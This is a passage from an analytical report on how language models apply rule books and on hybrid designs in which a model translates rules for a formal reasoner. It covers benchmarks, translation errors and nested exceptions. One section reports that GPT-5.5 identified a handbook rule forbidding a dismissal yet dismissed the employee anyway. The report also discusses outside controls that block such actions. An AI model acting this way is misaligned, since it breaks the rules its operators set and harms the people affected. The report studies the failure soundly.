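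Xiao and Cai chose the tests and many of the cases deliberately, so their counts don't give a general error rate. They also didn't audit any of the four tests described above, but their results suggest how much errors could affect those scores. If 9 per cent of the tasks in HANDBOOK.md wrongly failed every correct run, fixing them would add at most nine points to Claude Fable 5's 36.2 per cent. A bug like LegalBench's could lower scores much more, but it would tend to bring all models' scores close to zero. Scores on HANDBOOK.md instead vary widely, and a reading of failed runs found real violations. In RuleTrek, 56 of the 240 problems failed the first human review, and the developers revised them until all passed. Ambiguous rules, like those Cao found in the airline policy, are harder to rule out in long handbooks.

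The corrected scores also make it less likely that current models are unable to apply rules. After the correction, GPT-6 Luna got 87 per cent of RuleArena's tax problems right, but it scored only 59.8 on RuleTrek's tax problems with the rules supplied. The problems and the marking differ, so the comparison is rough. One plausible reason for the gap is that RuleArena puts the case in the prompt, while in RuleTrek the model has to assemble the case from several files.

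### Knowing the requirement and acting on it

Sartor separates the belief that N requires A from the intention to do A, and connects them with the policy Int_j(A | O_N A), agent j's intention to do A if N requires it. In a system with a separate reasoner, a designer can make this connection automatic, so that the agent drops any plan the reasoner finds forbidden. A language model that handles the whole task has no such fixed connection, because its conclusion about the rules is just more text, which may or may not affect what it does next.

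GPT-5.5's dismissal of the employee is the best evidence that the connection can fail. If H is the handbook, the model had found the norm and the fact that together support

O_H ¬E_GPT Dismissed(employee)

and it dismissed her anyway. Panavas and colleagues don't report that it explicitly drew this conclusion, so it might have stopped one step short. Either way, finding the norm and the relevant fact wasn't enough to make it comply.

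The tests can't show how common this is. In RuleTrek, models never have to act. HANDBOOK.md and CXBench score the whole procedure at once, so an agent that fails to tell the customer about written confirmation may have overlooked the duty, misunderstood it, or known about it and left it out. Panavas and colleagues don't count how many failures fit each pattern. RuleTrek's results suggest that many errors arise before a model would act, since even the best model scored only 60 when given the right rules.

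For the most important rules, Panavas and colleagues recommend controls outside the model, such as a program that blocks a dismissal until it finds the written authorisation. This protects the employee whichever step the model gets wrong. But someone has to encode each control, and a control on one action doesn't ensure that the agent does the other things the rules require. CXBench's software filed only drafts the customer had confirmed, but most runs still failed on process.

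None of the four tests covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent, and RuleTrek includes no Claude model at all. CXBench's newest OpenAI agent is GPT-5.4. Scores can change quickly. The best result on HANDBOOK.md rose from 21.9 to 36.2 per cent between June and July 2026 because of one new model. More reasoning time improved scores less reliably. It raised Claude Fable 5's score by two points, left GPT-5.5's unchanged and lowered GLM 5.2's by almost three.

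A higher score from a newer model wouldn't show which step had improved. To find out, a tester could give the model each case twice, once asking what the handbook requires and once asking it to do the work. The tester could then count how often the model states a duty correctly but violates it when doing the work.

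## Language models that translate rules for a formal reasoner

A language model that works directly from a rule book has to find, read and apply the rules again for each case. In a hybrid design, a model translates the rule book into formal rules once, and a formal reasoner then applies them to each case. The main attraction is that this saves the labour of encoding the rules by hand. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, cite anecdotal figures that an experienced person can encode four or five pages of law a day.

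### From text to answer

The table shows the design applied to the tax on house sales, where n1 is the tax and n2 is the exemption for sellers who bought early and lived in the house.

| Step | In Tom's case | How an error can enter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A model translates the text | it writes n1 and n2 | it leaves out n2, or writes "or" for "and" |
| 2. A person or program checks the rules | they try the rules on sellers whose tax they know | none of those sellers qualifies for the exemption |
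| 3. A model extracts the facts | it reads Tom's letter and records that he never lived in the house | it counts a summer visit as living there |
| 4. A reasoner derives the answer | Tom must pay | only through a bug in the reasoner |
| 5. The derivation serves as explanation | Tom sees the sale, the tax rule and the conclusion | he can't see a rule that is missing |

At step 1, the same text can yield different rules on different runs. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) reports this problem in its own system, which translates policies on who may access which data, even though the system's prompts prescribe a fixed format. According to *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), ambiguous wording can lead to incomplete or wrong rules, and models sometimes invent plausible rules.

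At step 2, a program can check that the rules are well formed, run and pass a set of tests. Someone who knows the policy has to judge whether they mean what the text means. Amazon's commercial version of the design makes this expert review optional. In *A neurosymbolic approach to natural language formalization and verification*, its developers claim over 99 per cent soundness, which roughly measures how rarely the system approves something it shouldn't. A system can score well on that measure by approving very little, so a buyer would also want to know how often it rejects correct answers.

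Step 3 can require judgment as well as copying facts out of a letter. If a website bans disruptive messages, the main difficulty is deciding whether a particular message is disruptive, and nobody can do that when translating the policy. Logitext (2026), a language for adding logical structure to documents, therefore alternates between a model's reading of the text and a solver's reasoning. According to its developers, alternating worked better on a content moderation test than finishing the translation first.

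The derivation alone is a poor explanation at step 5. Tom's derivation doesn't mention the exemption, so it would be the same if the model had never translated n2. A useful explanation also lists the exceptions the reasoner tried and why each one failed.

### Translating a telecoms code

Horner and colleagues studied step 1 on the part of the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code that tells phone companies how to handle complaints. They had a model cut the text into short passages, then asked eight models, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to translate 22 of the passages into defeasible deontic logic. The best prompt contained three worked examples and told the model to define its terms, set out the if-then structure, and identify obligations, permissions and prohibitions before writing the rules.

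One provision allows a company to close a complaint only "with the consent of the Consumer or former Customer" or if it has complied with clause (c), (d) or (e). Slightly simplified, a complete translation is:

k1: Complaint(x) ⇒ O ¬Close(x)

k2: Complaint(x) ∧ Consent(x) ⇒ P Close(x)

k3: Complaint(x) ∧ CompliedC(x) ⇒ P Close(x)

Two more rules, k4 and k5, repeat k3 for clauses (d) and (e). One example of a faulty translation includes all the permissions but omits k1. A reasoner with those rules would find no ban on closing complaints, so a company could close a complaint even if the customer objected.

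Another error makes the rules too strict. The models wrote conditions like CompliedC(x), but when they translated clause (c), they didn't write a rule that concludes CompliedC(x). Unless someone enters CompliedC(x) by hand, k3 can never apply, and the translated rules don't allow a company to close the complaint even if it has done everything in clause (c). A program could catch this error by listing every condition that no rule establishes and no user can supply.

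The models also gave the same thing different names. The experts used resolvable15Days throughout, while the models switched between resolveIn15Days, resolvedBy15Days and other names, and a reasoner treats these as unrelated statements. Showing the models their earlier terms led them to reuse those terms more, but often in the wrong places.

Horner and colleagues left out priorities between rules because few passages needed them. But the closing rule needs one, because k1 and k2 conflict if the customer consents, and without a priority the reasoner can establish neither the ban nor the permission. The company then has only a weak permission to do what the code expressly allows.

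Horner and colleagues halved a translation's score if it didn't cover the whole passage. They then asked five questions about each rule, on its syntax, meaning, type of duty, conditions and choice of names. If a rule failed one question, it failed all the later ones. Separately, they compared the output with 52 rules that experts had written for the same passages.

| Model and method | Rules written | Full matches | Share of the 52 expert rules |
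| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 36 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 32 | 62% |
| GPT-4o after training on 44 other passages | 45 | 36 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, all passages at once | 36 | 29 | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 picks the terms, GPT-4o writes the rules | 44 | 29 | 56% |

The models never confused an obligation with a permission in this comparison, but the best runs failed to reproduce 16 of the experts' rules. Some mismatches come from the experts' mistakes. For example, one clause requires the company to explain its priorities to a customer who is unhappy with the timetable or who asks for urgent treatment. The experts' rules omit customers who ask for urgent treatment, so models that included them lost marks.

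One of the worked examples in the prompt is also questionable. The code forbids some companies to disclose personal information unless this is required to manage a complaint with the ombudsman or the customer consents. The example turns the ombudsman exception into a duty to disclose the information on request, but the passage arguably creates no such duty.

Experts also disagree with one another. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. Their translations matched in meaning for about 3 per cent of rules when they worked independently, and for 26 to 53 per cent after they settled on common terms. The 69 per cent is respectable by comparison, though the texts and measures differ. The models in Horner and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier, so it is a better guide to the kinds of mistake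 to look for than to how often current models make them.

### Nested exceptions

A formal reasoner should handle exceptions to exceptions correctly if its rules are right, but language models sometimes fail to. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) compared several models with the reasoner of Aethis, a company that is piloting its system with British immigration solicitors. Only 99 of the paper's 225 scenarios concern the British Nationality Act, which Sergot's group had encoded forty years earlier. Those 99 cover two requirements for citizenship, knowledge of life in the UK and of English, and the strongest models got them all right.

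The failures came in 68 scenarios about an invented law on spacecraft crews and 58 about an invented insurance policy for building projects. Under the spacecraft law, an applicant normally needs 500 flight hours and a licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), unless the mission is orbital (C). Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt in any case (D). An applicant therefore meets the requirement if

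A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through D. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 accepted the applicant every time.

| Correct answers | Spacecraft, March 2026 | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, March | Insurance, April |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aethis reasoner | 68 of 68 | 68 of 68 | 58 of 58 | 74 of 74 |
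| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | not retested | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 68 of 68 | not tested | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 | not tested | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 | not tested | 72 of 74 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 of 68 | not retested | not tested | not tested |

In March, Opus 4.6 made consistent errors. Simpson and colleagues took the seven spacecraft scenarios it had failed and ran each one ten times. All 70 answers wrongly rejected someone who qualified, so a majority vote over several runs would not have helped. A prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately cut the wrongful rejections from seven to four, but it also produced 20 wrongful acceptances.

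By April most of these failures had disappeared, although the model's name and the prompt were the same. Simpson and colleagues then wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios. The reasoner got all 20 right, as did GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort, and Opus 4.7 got 18. The team tested no newer model. In *InsLogicBench*, a separate test on insurance claims, eight models had significant difficulty with exception clauses.

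Several strong models stopped failing on most nested exceptions within weeks, so the case for the reasoner can't rest on those failures. Simpson and colleagues rely more on the fact that a model's accuracy can change over time. A company that tested Sonnet 4.6 in March would have had a slightly less accurate system in April without changing anything.

### How independent is the perfect score?

The Aethis reasoner ran the same formal rules that served as the answer key. Its perfect score therefore shows that it computes what those rules imply, but is little evidence that the rules capture the law. Simpson and colleagues themselves attribute the result to running the rules exactly, and they do not claim that the system is guaranteed to find all the relevant text or translate it correctly.

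Some of the answers came partly from a separate source. The researchers checked the English-language answers by hand against official guidance, and Doake, who wrote the immigration scenarios and their formal rules, is an immigration solicitor. For the 20 harder insurance scenarios, they wrote down the expected outcome and the reasons before running the reasoner. But the same team wrote the rules, and no insurance professional checked the answers. The scenarios also supplied the facts as ready-made values, such as an age or a number of hours, so the comparison skipped step 3 as well as step 1.

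A fairer test used nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal problems. A model wrote the rules from each task's published description, Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts from each case, and the reasoner derived the answer. The researchers chose three of the tasks because each combines several conditions, and drew the other six at random.

| Correct answers | Hybrid | Sonnet 4.6 alone | Opus 4.7 alone |
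| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| three chosen tasks, 99 cases | 96 | 75 | 88 |
| six random tasks, 850 cases | 804 | 796 | 791 |

The hybrid has a large lead on the chosen tasks, but its developers refined their instructions for those tasks using all the test cases, including these 99. They held back the test cases for the random tasks, where the hybrid's lead over each Claude model was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the random tasks involve deciding whether a single clause has a particular meaning, so a reasoner has little to combine. The results are consistent with formal reasoning helping most with rules that have several parts, but a new set of tasks with such rules, and with the test cases held back, would be much better evidence.

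GPT-5.4 alone did far worse, getting 595 of the 949 cases right, mainly because it tended to answer "yes" when the prompt contained examples. On one task, removing the examples raised its score from 83 to 143 out of 154, still below the hybrid's 150.

### Direct answers and answers from a solver

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) lets a model either answer directly or translate the statute and the facts into a program in Prolog, the language used to encode the Nationality Act, and run it. Its 6,232 tasks cover US federal tax, airline baggage, immigration and state housing law. The best result was 44.4 per cent on the hardest tax calculations, and 46.6 on the hardest housing questions, which were scored on a 100-point scale that weights each type of answer equally. Extra training improved the programs but didn't make the models reliable at solving the tasks.

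If a model writes a new program for each case, a solver can't correct the faults in those programs. This approach also lacks step 2, because nobody reviews a program that the model writes for one taxpayer and then discards. A rule base used for thousands of taxpayers, by contrast, justifies a careful review.

Checking only the final answer can miss errors in a program. Xiao and Cai examined a *DeonticBench* reference program for determining whether a certain tax followed from the statute. It correctly answered yes, but its tax brackets had no lower income limits, so it could also derive two other amounts for the same return. In the program where two errors about exemptions cancelled out, fixing only the double-counted dependant made the answer wrong, because it cut the exemptions from the correct $4,000 to $2,000.

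*Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) reports better results for translation. It uses answer set programming, as the Utrecht researchers did to test stability, and checks whether decisions stay the same when the input changes. A model working alone may change its decision if the tone shifts or the rules appear in a different order. On two sets of problems, the paper found that using formal logic brought significant gains and required processing only a fraction of the text.

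Those gains are for objective policies, such as a fee that depends on a bag's weight. With a subjective condition such as "reasonable", the model still has to make the judgement that decides the case. *Policy-as-Logic* also draws on RuleArena. Xiao and Cai found that some of RuleArena's tax answers were wrong, though they don't claim that this affected its published scores.

Better access to the text can also improve direct answers. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) gave models the statute as a file they could search as they worked. According to the *DeonticBench* project page, the strongest models improved by 15 to 30 per cent on the hard tax calculations, while weaker open models got worse by 11 to 23 per cent and used up to four times as much text. So part of the difficulty for strong models was finding the right provision, and translating the statute once would also address that.

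### A baggage rule without its exception

A translation can be well formed and consistent but still wrong. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, September 2026) describes a program that creates test cases for customer service agents. It first has a model extract the rules from a company's policy, then invents customers whose requests could lead an agent to break them. The extracted rules are in ordinary English, but extracting them is much like the first half of step 1.

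The researchers listed 63 rules by hand from three policies. The model extracted 74, partly because it divided the text differently. By the researchers' count, 94.6 per cent of the extracted rules were correct, and the model found 92.1 per cent of the rules on their list. The model made almost no errors on the shop's policy and a set of rules for a mobile device. On the airline's policy, four of the 40 extracted rules were wrong (90 per cent correct), and four of the 32 listed rules were missing (87.5 per cent covered).

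One of the errors concerned baggage. The policy gives each passenger a free allowance and lets them bring more bags for $50 each. The model's version said that baggage must not exceed the free allowance. In the report's notation, the policy and the misreading are roughly:

Policy: ExtraBag(b) ⇒ O E_Passenger Pay50(b)

Misreading: ExtraBag(b) ⇒ O ¬E_Airline Accept(b)

A reasoner with the second rule would turn away every passenger who offered to pay. The error is hard to spot because the rule sounds like something an airline might say. EDGEGEN checks its test cases against a database of customers and flights, but Abichandani and colleagues point out that real data doesn't make a misread rule right. Listing unestablished conditions would expose the dead reference in the telecoms code, but it wouldn't expose this error, because everything in the rule is defined. A test passenger with one extra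 bag and $50 would expose the error, provided that whoever wrote the test had read the policy and not the extracted rule.

### Consistent answers and consistent mistakes

A mistranslated baggage rule would affect every passenger with an extra bag in the same way, while a language model that applied the policy directly and occasionally misread it would wrong fewer people. This is the main objection to formal execution, and a serious one for an airline or a tax office.

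But a model can err as consistently as a faulty rule, as Opus 4.6 did in its 70 wrong answers. There was no rule to correct, so the researchers could only reword the prompt, and their attempt caused more errors than it removed. By contrast, someone who finds the baggage error can replace one line, rerun the old tests and identify the passengers whom the airline turned away. This is a strong reason to prefer formal rules when many people depend on the same provision, as long as the people affected can see the rule and have somewhere to complain.

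The consistency also has limits. In the LegalBench test, a language model extracted the facts for each case, so an unannounced change to that model could alter the answers even if the rules stayed the same. Fixed rules also go out of date when the law changes. The Aethis reasoner compiles a chain of exceptions into a single formula, like the one for flight hours, so adding an exemption means translating, testing and compiling again. Simpson and colleagues keep the earlier test cases to guard against accidental damage to old rules, but someone has to update any case whose correct answer has changed under the new law.

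A control outside the model, like the one Panavas and colleagues suggest for dismissals, can also be wrong if it relies on translated rules. It would enforce the misread baggage rule even against an agent that had understood the policy correctly. The control should therefore let the agent refer a case to a person when the agent's reading of the text conflicts with the formal rule. In the case of the extra bag, that conflict might be the first sign that the translation is wrong.
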